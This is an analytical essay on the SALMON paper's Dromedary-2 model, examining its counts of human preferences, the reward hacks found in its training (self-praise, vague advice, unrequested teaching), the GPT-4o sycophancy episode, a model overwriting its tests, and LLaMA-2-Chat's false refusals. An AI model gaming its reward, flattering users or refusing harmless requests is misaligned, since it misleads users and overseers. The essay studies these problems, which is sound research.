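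### Six examples and 31 principles

Under Self-Align, each of Dromedary-2's six demonstrations influenced the whole supervised dataset, whereas each of Meta's 27,540 demonstrations was a single training example.

The paper describes the six examples as manually crafted, but according to its appendix, the sixth came directly from FastChat, the open-source chatbot software of LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna. In that example, a user asks for creative ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday, and the assistant gives eight numbered suggestions. Borrowing one example makes little difference to the amount of human labor, but Sun and colleagues do not say whether a person or a model wrote the answer. If ChatGPT wrote it, Dromedary-2 would owe a little of its style to a stronger assistant, which they otherwise take care to avoid.

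Sun and colleagues also counted prompts differently than in their earlier work. In the original Self-Align paper, they included 195 seed prompts in their total of fewer than 300 lines, and the base model generated the other prompts. For Dromedary-2, they used 157,500 existing prompts, most of them written by people, and counted none. Prompts are neither demonstrations nor preferences, so they do not belong in either column of the comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat. But leaving them out makes the reduction in human input from the earlier model to Dromedary-2 look larger than it is.

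The 31 principles are the 17 in the Self-Align prompt and the 14 from reinforcement learning. That total omits the ten principles used for labeling, five of which repeat the wording of reinforcement learning principles. It also omits the negative versions of those ten and the three added principles against reward hacks. Counting each distinct text once gives

$$17 + 14 + 5 + 10 + 3 = 49.$$

Forty-nine sentences is still very little writing, so the undercount barely affects the comparison. Leaving out the three added principles is more interesting because researchers wrote them after reading the policy's responses, which makes them human feedback, though very compact, on the model in training.

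### Where the existing preferences came from

The 320,000 preferences belong to preference model pre-training, a first round of reward model training on existing datasets. Anthropic had used such a stage in its own RLHF work. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build values into language models, reports that Anthropic first trained its reward models on data from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as the preference signal. Anthropic then trained them on crowdworkers' comparisons of model responses, keeping only those in which the worker had expressed more than the weakest level of preference.

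SALMON uses the crowdworkers' comparisons in the first round and synthetic preferences in the second. It takes 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. That is nearly all of the collection, which has about 166,000 comparisons by Meta's count, and almost five times the 33,207 preference labels that the paper's table lists for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model.

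The other 160,000 came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and Sun and colleagues call them "synthetic preferences". Stanford describes SHP as 385,000 collective human preferences, taken from 18 Reddit forums on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each entry contains a post that asks a question and two comments that answer it, all written by people.

The preference comes from the comments' scores, which are roughly upvotes minus downvotes. Early comments have more time to collect votes, so a higher score alone does not prove that readers preferred a comment. SHP therefore uses a pair only when the later comment has the higher score. For example, if a comment written at noon has 12 points and one written at three o'clock has 40, the later one becomes the preferred response. If the scores were reversed, SHP would leave the pair out, because the extra three hours could explain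 the noon comment's lead.

Both halves of the pre-training data are human preferences. The paper calls SHP synthetic, perhaps because a rule infers its labels from votes. But no language model wrote the comments or chose between them, so SHP is not synthetic in the sense the paper uses for its own preference data.

SHP's labels are less direct than Anthropic's. Reddit shows scores publicly, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts more votes. The more popular comment is not necessarily more accurate. SHP also covers only helpfulness, so whatever the reward model learned about harm from existing human preferences came mainly from Anthropic's crowdworkers.

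Results from a smaller reward model, Stanford's SteamSHP-XL, suggest how much those harmlessness comparisons matter. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on SHP and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Its preferences match those of Anthropic's crowdworkers on 66.8% of the Helpful test set but only 34.2% of the Harmless one, well below chance. When a user asks for something dangerous, the response that looks more helpful is often more harmful, and a model trained only on helpfulness will tend to choose it. SALMON's reward model had already reached about 70% on the Harmless set before it was given any principles. Its larger size may explain some of the difference, but a larger model trained only on helpfulness would still not learn that a refusal can be the better response.

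### How the comparison looks with everything in it

The paper's figure of zero is defensible because the researchers hired nobody to compare responses, and anyone can download and reuse the two datasets. Lambert notes that getting the most out of human preference data can mean spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, writing detailed instructions, and managing annotators. SALMON required none of this. The paper also discloses the pre-training data in its main text and says it follows Meta's practice, and its table omits public preferences for both assistants.

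The borrowed preferences also do not compare Dromedary-2's own responses. According to Anthropic, the helpfulness comparisons came from its 52-billion-parameter base models and later versions trained during the project, and the harmlessness comparisons came only from the base models. SHP's responses are Reddit comments. All of this data is old and general-purpose, whereas Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest models.

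A table that includes the public data would look like this:

| Human input | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6, one of them borrowed | 27,540, plus some public data |
| New preferences, on the model's own responses | 0 | 1,418,091 |
| Preferences from existing datasets | 320,000 | Up to about 1.5 million |
| All preferences | 320,000 | Up to about 2.9 million |

The last two figures for LLaMA-2-Chat are upper limits because Meta sampled from the public datasets when it mixed its training data. At those limits, LLaMA-2-Chat used about nine times as many human preferences as Dromedary-2. The ratio is nearer 19 to 1 in tokens, based on the average lengths Meta reports for each dataset, because Meta's own comparisons involve much longer texts than Anthropic's. Dromedary-2 did use human preferences, but it needed far less human supervision than LLaMA-2-Chat, and its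 advantage in newly collected data is as large as the paper says.

The paper's table also counts borrowed data inconsistently. It lists 9,846 demonstrations for Guanaco, another open assistant, whose developers took them from the public OpenAssistant collection. By the same standard, it should count the borrowed preferences for Dromedary-2. The AlpacaEval table in the appendix has the same problem. It ranks Dromedary-2 first among models with fewer than 10,000 human annotations, but counting Anthropic's comparisons would remove it from that group.

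Whether to count the existing human preferences depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory deciding how to spend its budget can reasonably ignore them because they are free. But Sun and colleagues also present SALMON as a step towards supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to evaluate. Such tasks would have no large public collection of reliable human judgements, so a result that may depend on 320,000 human judgements is weaker evidence that the method would work on them. The evidence is also weaker for languages and specialist subjects that the public datasets hardly cover.

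### From "eliminating" to "reducing"

Sun and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the first version that adjusting the principles influences the trained policy while "eliminating the reliance on the collection of online human preferences". They changed "eliminating" to "reducing" in the second version. On the conference's page for the paper, they describe eliminating the reliance on "exhaustive" online collection, which is a slightly weaker claim than the first.

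"Online" here means that people compare the policy's responses as it trains. The Dromedary-2 run used no such comparisons, so even the first wording is accurate for that run. The more cautious verb suits a general claim better, because one successful run cannot show that nobody using the method will ever need fresh preferences. Neither wording covers the existing preferences, and the change of verb does not correct the impression left by the zero in the table.

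### The missing synthetic-only run

The count cannot show how much Dromedary-2 depended on the existing preferences. An experiment could test this by skipping the reward model's pre-training stage, so that it learned only from synthetic preferences, then repeating the other steps and comparing the resulting policy with Dromedary-2, but SALMON reports no such run.

If the synthetic-only policy matched Dromedary-2 on chat, truthfulness and safety, the paper's main claim would be much stronger. The existing human preferences would have been convenient but not necessary, and reporting zero human preference labels would be fair in substance. If the policy barely improved on its starting point, most of what the reward model learned about good responses would have come from people. SALMON would then be a way to steer a reward model trained on human preferences. It would still let researchers reuse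 public data with a new policy, but it would not be evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback.

A split result seems more likely than either. The model that judged the synthetic pairs was much better at judging helpfulness than harmlessness, so its labels may be good enough to train a reward model on what helps a user but not on what to refuse. In that case, synthetic preferences could replace human ones for helpfulness, but safety would still need human comparisons or a better judge. That would be awkward, because earlier work had used AI feedback mainly for safety.

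The run might also start well, but the policy might then find more reward hacks or find them earlier. Sun and colleagues say the pre-training stage is meant to improve generalization and prevent reward hacking, but they also credit the added principles with stopping hacks. No run separates the two, so the human data may deserve some of the credit given to the principles.

A reward model trained only on the synthetic dataset could do badly for lack of variety, even if the labels were good, because the dataset has only about 9,800 distinct pairs of responses, compared with 320,000 existing preferences. The researchers could have tested this by sampling pairs for the 150,000 prompts they already had. Judging those pairs in the same way would take about 3 million passes through the model, which is a large job but requires no annotators.

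The opposite run, with the bonuses but no principles, would be just as informative if it used the reward model as it stood after pre-training. If that policy did as well as Dromedary-2, the synthetic preferences would have added control over the scores but done little to improve the assistant. Sun and colleagues had already trained this reward model and measured its accuracy, so they only needed to run reinforcement learning against it.

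## Three reward hacks and the principles written to stop them

SALMON defends against reward hacking mainly by adding a principle against each hack observed. Sun and colleagues found three hacks in preliminary runs and wrote a principle against each, without changing the reward model's weights. They call these principles "markedly effective", but they took measurements for only one hack, in which the policy praises its own answers, and they measured the reward model's scores rather than the policy's behavior.

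### General advice, self-praise and unrequested teaching

The policy often gave high-level advice when the user needed a concrete solution. For example, if a user requested a script to rename every photo in a folder by date, the policy might recommend choosing a naming scheme, backing up the files and testing on a small sample, but not provide the script. Each point is true and relevant, so the response could still score well under the Comprehensive and Analytical Structure principles, which favor many well-ordered points. The Specific principle would count against the response, but it is not among the 14 used in reinforcement learning.

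The policy also often praised its own responses, usually at the end. This is the clearest hack of the three because self-praise doesn't help the user. It can work because the reward model is a language model and the response is part of its input. That input ends with the unfinished sentence "The quality of the output is", so praise a few lines earlier may raise the score.

Sun and colleagues do not discuss where the self-praise came from. One possible source is the Self-Align prompt. In each of its six worked examples, the user eventually replies "Good job!" and the assistant expresses thanks. The base model wrote the supervised training data with these examples in its context, so it may have copied some of the praise into its answers. A few such cases are enough, because reinforcement learning makes any high-scoring behavior more common.

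The remaining hack was unrequested teaching. For example, after solving a mathematics problem, the policy would add a similar one. The principles "Educational and Engaging" and "Comprehensive" both favor such additions. Whether this counts as a hack depends on the user, since a student might welcome a second example.

All three habits tend to make responses longer, which the length bonus rewards on general questions. On reasoning questions the bonus becomes a penalty, so a second worked example of 200 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.4 points. This discourages unrequested teaching in mathematics even without an added principle. Sun and colleagues do not report whether their preliminary runs already included the penalty, so if the extra examples disappeared, the penalty may be part of the reason.

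### One sentence per hack

Sun and colleagues read the policy's outputs and wrote a principle prohibiting each recurring fault. They added these principles to the reward model's annotation guideline, alongside the three drawn at random for each prompt, and trained the policy with the same reward model. The principle against self-praise is that the AI "should avoid commenting its own response". The other two target high-level advice given instead of a solution and teaching that the user did not request.

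A good prohibition affects the score only when a response violates it. The reward model's training suits this well, because each synthetic label followed the principle with the largest preference gap between two responses. An added principle against self-praise should produce a large gap when only one response praises itself. If neither does, it produces no gap, and the other principles determine the preference.

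General advice is harder to prohibit this way. Most good responses contain some general remarks, so two responses will usually differ only in how much of the answer is general. That difference may be small, and a vague response could still win by being livelier or more comprehensive. The added principles should therefore work best against self-praise, which a response either contains or does not.

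The reward model also has to interpret prohibitions correctly. Sun and colleagues credit this ability to the negated principles in its training data, which gave it examples of guidelines that count against a response. But they report no comparison with a reward model trained without negated principles. Some of the positive principles already contained prohibitions, such as the Ethical principle's rule against endorsing risky activities, and a 70-billion-parameter language model may have needed no special training to interpret "avoid".

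Anthropic had already reworded its principles after seeing overtrained Constitutional AI models, but it had to generate new labels and train another reward model for the new wording to take effect. In SALMON, adding a principle changes the scores immediately, without new labels or another reward model.

### What a written principle can replace

Writing a sentence takes minutes, so Sun and colleagues are right that their method makes a correction far easier than collecting fresh comparisons.

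Still, to write a principle, someone has to notice a pattern in the responses, recognize it as a fault and describe it. Annotators comparing two responses can prefer one without knowing exactly what is wrong with the other, and retraining on thousands of these choices can correct the fault without anyone having to describe it.

Which method works better depends partly on how common the hack is. If a share $p$ of responses contains self-praise, the share of random pairs in which exactly one response contains it is

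$$2p(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.1$, 18% of pairs contain exactly one self-praising response, so 1,000 comparisons include about 180 that could teach the reward model to penalize self-praise. At $p = 0.99$, only 2% do, because both responses in nearly every pair are self-praising. Comparisons then remove the habit slowly, but anyone who reads ten outputs will notice it, so written principles have an advantage against a hack that appears in almost all of the policy's responses.

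Principles written to stop reward hacks are less useful when the hacks are rare. If a hack appears in 1% of responses, a researcher who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no examples. A researcher who sees one or two may take them for ordinary mistakes rather than something the reward model encourages.

A reader can see all three of SALMON's hacks without checking any facts. An invented date or citation is much harder to spot, and harder to prohibit, because the reward model can only penalize violations it can detect. The "Honest and Accurate" and "Candor" principles already favor true statements, yet Dromedary-2 still sometimes presents unverified information as fact. More such principles would probably change little unless the reward model could check the statements.

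Sun and colleagues based their descriptions of the hacks on their own inspections. In a footnote, they suggest that language models could instead summarize the patterns in a policy's outputs. This would help with rare patterns, since a model can read far more outputs than a person. Someone would still have to decide which patterns are faults, and a model that shared the reward model's preferences might not flag them.

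Developers need to look for reward hacks even when a model scores well on other measures. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything users told it. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model treated this as a powerful discovery. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update on April 28, 2025, three days after releasing it. Someone could easily have written a principle against such flattery, but only after recognizing the problem.

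### The self-praise test

To test the principle against self-praise, Sun and colleagues added a short passage to response pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The passage begins "This response perfectly engages with the instruction" and calls the response helpful, natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific. They measured how often each scorer still favored the response the crowdworker preferred. The table gives these percentages with and without the praise.

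| Scorer | Unaltered pairs | Pairs with praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model before principle training | 71.8 | 56.3 |
| Reward model with helpful principles | 72.1 | 17.3 |
| Reward model with safety principles | 59.2 | 15.0 |
| Reward model with added principles against self-praise | 69.8 | 89.8 |
| Supervised model, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4 | 20.0 |
| Supervised model, asked which response is more harmless | 67.2 | 19.1 |

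Sun and colleagues do not say which response in each pair received the praise, but the results make sense only if it was the worse one. Praise on both responses would have mostly canceled out, leaving accuracy near 70%. If they had chosen a response at random, even a scorer that always favored praise would have been right half the time, so accuracy could not have dropped to 17.3%.

Praise on the better response would fit the numbers only if the reward model penalized praise heavily under ordinary principles and rewarded it when the guideline prohibits it. That would contradict both the hack seen in training and the wording of the added principle.

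When the praise is added to the worse response, a scorer that always favors praise has 0% accuracy, one that always rejects it has 100%, and one that ignores it has the same accuracy as on unaltered pairs. The reward model is therefore very vulnerable to self-praise under the helpful and safety principles, and the added principle makes it reject self-praise instead of favoring it.

The added principle made the reward model detect and penalize the praise, but did not make it a better judge of quality. It scored 89.8% on pairs where the praise always marks the worse response, so a text search for the praise could score 100% without any understanding of the answers. On unaltered pairs, the reward model scored 69.8%, slightly below its 72.1% with helpful principles.

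A rough calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose that the better response's lead in score varies across pairs according to a normal distribution, and that praise changes a response's score by the same amount every time. If accuracy is $a$ on unaltered pairs and $a'$ on pairs with praise, the value of the praise, in standard deviations of the lead, is

$$\delta = \Phi^{-1}(a) - \Phi^{-1}(a'),$$

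where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal curve. This gives 0.4 before principle training, 1.5 with helpful principles, 1.3 with safety principles and −0.8 with the added principle.

With helpful principles, the better response scores an average of only 0.6 higher on the same scale. Three sentences of praise raise a response's score by more than twice that margin. With the added principle, the same three sentences lower the score by more than the margin.

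The calculation also predicts an accuracy of about 41% on a test that Sun and colleagues did not report, which would put the praise on the better responses and keep the added principle. Such low accuracy would not be a problem for training, because the policy can always leave the praise out and should get a higher score when it does.

### Principle training made the problem worse

Praise lowered the reward model's accuracy by 15.5 points before principle training. After the training, it lowered accuracy by 54.8 points with helpful principles and 44.2 with safety principles. The added principle therefore repairs a weakness that principle training had made much worse. The test is evidence that new principles can prevent reward hacking, as Sun and colleagues say, but they do not discuss how much principle training increased the weakness.

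The praise may work partly because its wording resembles the principles used to train the reward model. The passage describes the response as natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific, and the principles include Natural and Fluent, Honest and Accurate, and Specific and Comprehensive. A reward model trained to reward these qualities may score a response somewhat higher for merely mentioning them. An ordinary reward model has no list of criteria in its input for the praise to match.

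The synthetic labels may also have contributed to the problem. In this test, the supervised model that produced them chose the praised response about 80% of the time, even though that response was worse. If some of the synthetic pairs contained self-praise or similarly confident claims, its labels would have trained the reward model to favor them. It is unknown how often the pairs contained such claims, and the supervised model might have chosen differently with the more detailed principles it used for labeling.

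Either way, the result bears on whether synthetic preferences can replace human ones. The reward model was less prone to rewarding self-praise when it was trained only on existing preferences, most of which reflect what people thought of a response after reading it. A team that used SALMON without any such data might face more hacks of this kind, and would have to find and prohibit each one.

### From the reward model to the policy

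The test does not involve a trained policy, but there is good reason to expect that the policy would stop praising itself. SALMON's KL penalty is so weak that, in the policy that exactly maximizes the training objective, a net gain or loss of 0.1 points would make a response about 150 times more or less likely relative to the alternatives. The actual run stopped well short of this optimum, but it moved the policy in the same direction.

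The added principle therefore has to make self-praise lower the total reward, even if only slightly. On general questions, the test passage of about 35 tokens would earn a length bonus of 0.17 points. The penalty under the added principle is roughly 0.75 points, several times the bonus, if the reward model's scores for two responses typically differ by a little under one point, as its accuracy suggests. This estimate assumes that the penalty stays as large when the guideline includes three other principles. Sun and colleagues could have checked the estimate by scoring the same responses with and without the praise under the guidelines used in training.

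The same sensitivity to small rewards makes new hacks likely. The added principle covers comments on the response, so it does not clearly cover praise for the user's question or the topic. In the samples, the trained policy opens its answer on quantum physics by calling the two concepts fascinating. The Vivid principle could easily explain this, so it is not evidence of a replacement hack, but a search for self-praise would miss this kind of change.

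*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a case in which one hack replaced another. In one experiment, the researchers changed the labels used to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. They then used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An earlier hack, in which the policy gave trivial responses, disappeared, but the policy then began putting its entire solution into one long step, which also exploited the reward. The disappearance of one hack is therefore not enough evidence that hacking has stopped. Because the experiment changed the reward model's training and not its instructions, it does not show that SALMON's principles had the same result.

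### How well supported "markedly effective" is

The claim that the added principles worked is plausible for self-praise, because the reward model clearly penalizes the test passage and reinforcement learning should pass that preference on to the policy. For general advice and unrequested teaching, Sun and colleagues report only their impression that the principles worked, with no measurements.

The simplest missing evidence is a count of how often each hack occurred before and after the principles were added. Two hundred outputs from each policy would be enough. If self-praise fell from 30% of responses to 3%, for example, the standard errors would be about 3 points and 1 point. General advice and unrequested teaching require more judgement to count, but two people could label the outputs independently and report how often they agreed.

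A full training run without the added principles would show how much those principles affected the finished assistant. The hacks might have been common but had little effect on benchmark scores, or the principles might have removed useful explanations along with the unwanted ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a more informative comparison. The researchers built two training environments with deliberate loopholes for Qwen3-4B, another small open model. In one, the model could overwrite the tests that checked its code. In the other, a medical conversation, it earned part of its reward for sycophancy. They compared several countermeasures with training in an environment without the loophole. The best countermeasures matched the performance of that training without a significant increase in hacking. SALMON's researchers could not have run the same control,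 because nobody can remove every flaw from a learned reward model, but they could have reported how often hacks occurred and how good the answers were.

The published samples give a little evidence about unrequested teaching. The mathematics answer adds no second problem, which is consistent with the added principle. But the quantum physics answer includes an unrequested section on applications, which suggests that the habit survived in some form, even in answers selected to show the method at its best.

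The policy's quality peaked early, which may be another sign that some reward hacking remained. This assumes that Sun and colleagues used the added principles in the final run, as their description implies.

### When the principles conflict

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write principles that cover every situation a model might meet, and that balancing conflicting principles can have unexpected results. They recommend involving ethicists and other affected people in choosing the principles, and note that a principle's effectiveness depends on the task. These caveats apply to all principles, but especially to prohibitions written quickly in response to a hack.

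The principle against self-praise covers any comment by the AI on its own response, while the Honest and Accurate principle calls for candor about the limits of its knowledge. A sentence such as "I am not certain of this date" is both a useful admission and a comment on the response. The test contains only praise, so it is unknown whether the reward model would also penalize admissions of doubt. If it did, the principle against self-praise would make the policy sound more certain than it should. Prohibiting only praise of the response would avoid this problem.

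The other two added principles can also conflict with what a user wants. Someone deciding whether to change careers may want general advice, and someone who asks for a thorough explanation wants to be taught. The reward model has to infer from the prompt when each prohibition applies, but its training didn't directly teach it to do this, because the principles were sampled at random for each prompt.

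Conflicts also become more likely as researchers add principles. Three drawn principles form three pairs that might conflict, and adding three more to the same guideline raises that to 15. A team that kept finding hacks would eventually have to test each new prohibition against the old ones and against examples of good responses that it might wrongly penalize. That would still be much less work than collecting preferences every week, but more than writing one sentence.

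## Steering the reward model with principles it was not trained on

An added principle corrects one habit, but Sun and colleagues claim more broadly that adjusting the principles gives researchers "full control" over the reward model's preferences and, through them, influence over the policy. Two experiments in their appendix test this. In the first, they tried to make a base model more helpful, harmless or honest by changing only the principles, which produced very small changes. In the second, they tried to make LLaMA-2-Chat refuse fewer harmless requests, but they did not measure refusals.

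### Three policies from one reward model

In the first experiment, Sun and colleagues skipped Self-Align and applied PPO directly to the LLaMA-2-70b base model, which already scored well on their test. They trained three policies for 20 to 50 steps, each with a different set of principles. The helpful set is the 14 principles from the main run, including some about ethics and honesty. The harmless set has 11 new principles, such as politely declining to help build a bomb. The honest set has eight, such as stating uncertainty openly and not feigning expertise.

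Some of the new principles could hardly affect a response's score. One is that the AI should keep learning from feedback on its harmful outputs, which it cannot do within a single response. Another is that it should admit an error when a user points one out, but the training prompts were opening messages, so there was no earlier answer to correct.

The test was HHH Eval, named for helpful, honest and harmless. According to *IterAlign* (2024), the benchmark's creators wrote roughly 50 comparisons for each of these qualities and added a category called "other". In the version Sun and colleagues used, the model answers multiple-choice questions about which response is better and writes no responses of its own, although PPO had trained it on the quality of its writing. The model could therefore become much more cautious in conversation without changing its score.

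*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of Anthropic's preference data, gives the number of questions in each category. With these numbers, each rounded accuracy in the SALMON paper fits only one count of correct answers:

| Category | Questions | Base model | Helpful principles | Harmless principles | Honest principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 59 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 54 |
| Harmless | 58 | 53 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
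| Honest | 61 | 47 | 47 | 48 | 49 |
| Other | 43 | 38 | 33 | 33 | 38 |
| All | 221 | 191 | 185 | 186 | 194 |

Each set of principles raised accuracy in its own category, from 0.90 to 0.92 for helpfulness (one answer), from 0.91 to 0.93 for harmlessness (one answer) and from 0.77 to 0.80 for honesty (two answers). Under the helpful and harmless principles, accuracy on "other" questions fell from 0.88 to 0.77 (five answers), and the total score also fell.

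A gain of one answer is no evidence of steering. Stopping PPO a few steps earlier or later could produce the same gain, and Sun and colleagues do not explain how they chose a stopping point between 20 and 50 steps. The honest principles also raised the helpful score by the same amount as the helpful principles did. The loss on "other" questions is larger but could also be chance. Even if only five answers changed, all five would change in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

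Comparing the trained policies with each other gives slightly better evidence. The policy trained on harmless principles got three more harmless questions right than the one trained on helpful principles, and three fewer helpful questions. Both differences are in the expected direction. If only six answers differed between the two policies, chance would produce this result one time in 64. If more answers differed and some canceled out, the evidence is weaker.

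The helpful principles matched LLaMA-2-Chat's accuracy in their category and the honest principles matched ChatGPT's in theirs, though Sun and colleagues describe both results as state-of-the-art. The harmless policy scored 0.93, while both of those assistants scored 0.95. That gap is one answer out of 58, so there is little to explain, although Sun and colleagues suggest reasons for it.

The training and test data may also overlap. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* traces the harmless questions to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and SALMON's reward model was trained on nearly all of it. Sun and colleagues report no check for shared conversations.

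### Choosing among 64 responses

In a simpler demonstration in the same paper, without reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used the supervised model to sample 64 responses to a prompt and the reward model to pick the best one under helpful, harmless and honest principles. The responses stay the same, so any difference in the choice comes from the principles.

One prompt was a request for a review of a symphony concert. Given the helpful principles, the reward model selected a lively review that praises performances of Beethoven, Tchaikovsky and Dvořák. Given the harmless principles, it selected a similar but vaguer review. Given the honest principles, it selected a seven-step plan for writing a review, beginning with attending the concert. That choice makes some sense, because the assistant had not been to any concert and both reviews were invented. But anyone who asks a chatbot for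 a concert review presumably knows it will be invented and wants it anyway.

For another prompt, an apology to a customer for a late order, the reward model selected almost the same letter under all three sets of principles. Sun and colleagues call the prompts cherry-picked, so the samples show that principles can change the reward model's choice, but not how often they do. Counting how often the three choices differed over a few hundred prompts would have taken little work and been more informative than the HHH Eval scores.

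### The attempt to reduce refusals

LLaMA-2-Chat had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* gives the example of a user who asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a computer program. The model refused, as if the question were about killing a living creature.

Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-Chat for 100 PPO steps using nine of the original 14 principles. They describe the five they removed as related to safety, but only two, Ethical and Privacy Protection, clearly are. The other three were Honest and Accurate, Candor, and Stand-Alone, so the change weakened the reward for truthful answers as well as for refusals.

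None of the nine remaining principles mentions refusing. A refusal should still score badly because it is neither comprehensive nor vivid, and none of these principles favors caution. This is an indirect way to discourage refusals with a reward model designed to follow written instructions. Adding a principle against declining harmless requests would have tested the method more directly.

LLaMA-2-Chat's MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95 after training. Its first-turn score rose from 7.04 to 7.17, while its second-turn score barely changed, from 6.73 to 6.72. The overall gain is about a third of the rough standard error for MT-Bench differences, so it could easily be chance. It is also weak evidence about refusals, because few MT-Bench questions would lead an assistant to refuse. Sun and colleagues nevertheless write in their introduction that the method is "proven to be effective in reducing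 the false refusals", but they report no refusal rate before or after training.

A suitable test, XSTest, was already available. Released in August 2023, it has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison. If training had lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's refusal rate on the safe prompts from 30% to 20%, for example, the difference would have been about two and a half standard errors. The unsafe prompts matter just as much, because a model that answers everything has no false refusals. A TruthfulQA score would have shown whether removing the honesty principles made the model less truthful.

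*RewardAnything* describes a later experiment that did use XSTest. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,000 prompts, using a reward model given a single detailed principle. The principle was to favor refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and offering gentle alternatives when a refusal was necessary. The trained policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original model, kept a high refusal rate on unsafe ones, and suggested alternatives more often. It also did better on safe prompts than a policy trained the same way with a leading conventional reward model. A written principle that directly addresses false refusals can therefore reduce them, at least a little.

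### Two later ways to train on principles

Neither SALMON experiment establishes how well a reward model follows unfamiliar principles in general. *RewardAnything*, from June 2025, criticizes the SALMON paper for not studying this systematically. It also states that the weights of SALMON's reward model were unavailable, although Sun had posted them in 2023.

*RewardAnything* introduced 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and used 150 of them for training. For each combination of prompt and principle, several language models wrote responses. Four strong models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then scored and ranked the responses by how well they followed the principle. An algorithm combined their judgements into one ranking by looking for the longest ordering that enough judges supported. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

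The reward model, which starts from Qwen3-8B, reads a principle, a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. The training reward is

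$$0.15\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.85\, r_{\text{accuracy}},$$

where the accuracy term penalizes a ranking mistake more heavily when the judges saw a large difference between the two responses. SALMON's labels discard the size of that difference.

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) starts from human comments instead, using a public dataset in which more than 7,000 annotators wrote short critiques of model responses. A language model extracted principles from each critique, decided whether the response satisfied them, and cited the supporting words. For example, a complaint that a program lacks comments becomes a "no" for including comments. Wang and colleagues discarded partial answers and kept a principle only when all the annotators of a response raised a similar point. About 33,000 of the 1.2 million extracted judgements remained, covering 1,414 different principles, most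 of them a single word such as "clarity".

They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and one principle. The reward is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$r(x, y, p) = \log P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, p) - \log P(\text{No} \mid x, y, p).$$

The reward is 2.2 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, and zero if it gives each 50%. Unlike SALMON's judge, this model rates each response separately, so it has no bias towards the first option. A second version, built on Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before answering and takes over 100 times as long.

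Both methods attach each judgement to one principle, and they cover many more principles than SALMON's ten. But one gets its labels from stronger AI models and the other from human comments, whereas SALMON's supervised model judged its own responses. A good result from either newer model is therefore evidence that reward models can learn to follow principles, but not that they can do so from labels as weak as SALMON's.

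### RABench and PrincipleBench

Each group also built a benchmark. *RewardAnything* introduces RABench, which uses the 50 principles left out of training. The same four judge models ranked the responses, and two people checked each ranking and kept it only if both found it valid. This left 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

PrincipleBench, from Wang and colleagues, has 487 pairs of responses. For each pair, three human annotators agreed that one response satisfied a particular principle and the other did not. The seven principles are clarity, accuracy, relevance, avoiding repetition, using the right language, including essential information and meeting the prompt's requirements.

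| Model | Trained to follow principles | RABench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 82.5 | – |
| RewardAnything-8B | Yes | 81.9 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, its starting model | No | 71.3 | – |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | No | 71.4 | – |
| Skywork, a conventional reward model | No | 63.0 | – |
| Nvidia's principle model | Yes | – | 91.6 |
| Nvidia's principle model with reasoning | Yes | – | 83.8 |
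| Nvidia's conventional reward model | No | – | 89.5 |

RewardAnything-8B gained more than ten points over its starting model and nearly matched GPT-4.1, which is much larger. The test principles were new to it, so it learned something general about applying principles. But GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges used to produce the RABench labels, and RewardAnything-8B learned from the same four, so some of its gain may come from learning those judges' preferences.

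RewardAnything-8B did much worse on PrincipleBench, even compared with Nvidia's conventional reward model, which reads no principles. Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring, which credits a model that compares responses only if it picks the right one in both orders. On another benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that RewardAnything-8B was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, but only 65.1% when it came second. PrincipleBench also states its principles as short phrases, such as "clarity of expression", which are closer to Nvidia's training data than to the full sentences that RewardAnything-8B learned from. Wang and colleagues could not test Nvidia's models on RABench because it was not yet public.

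Nvidia's conventional reward model scored 89.5% on PrincipleBench, only 2.1 points below Nvidia's principle model. That gap is about ten pairs, or roughly one standard error. A model can therefore score well on PrincipleBench without information about which principle a question tests. The seven principles all describe things that good responses usually do, so picking the better response overall is nearly always enough. RABench has a milder form of the same weakness. FsfairX scored 71.4% there without any training on principles, probably because the models that write the best responses are also best at following instructions about style.

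The comparison is more favorable to the principle model on avoiding repetition, where it got every pair right and the conventional model got 89.7% right. The principle model was slightly behind on accuracy, at 89.4% compared with 91.5%.

### The wording of a principle

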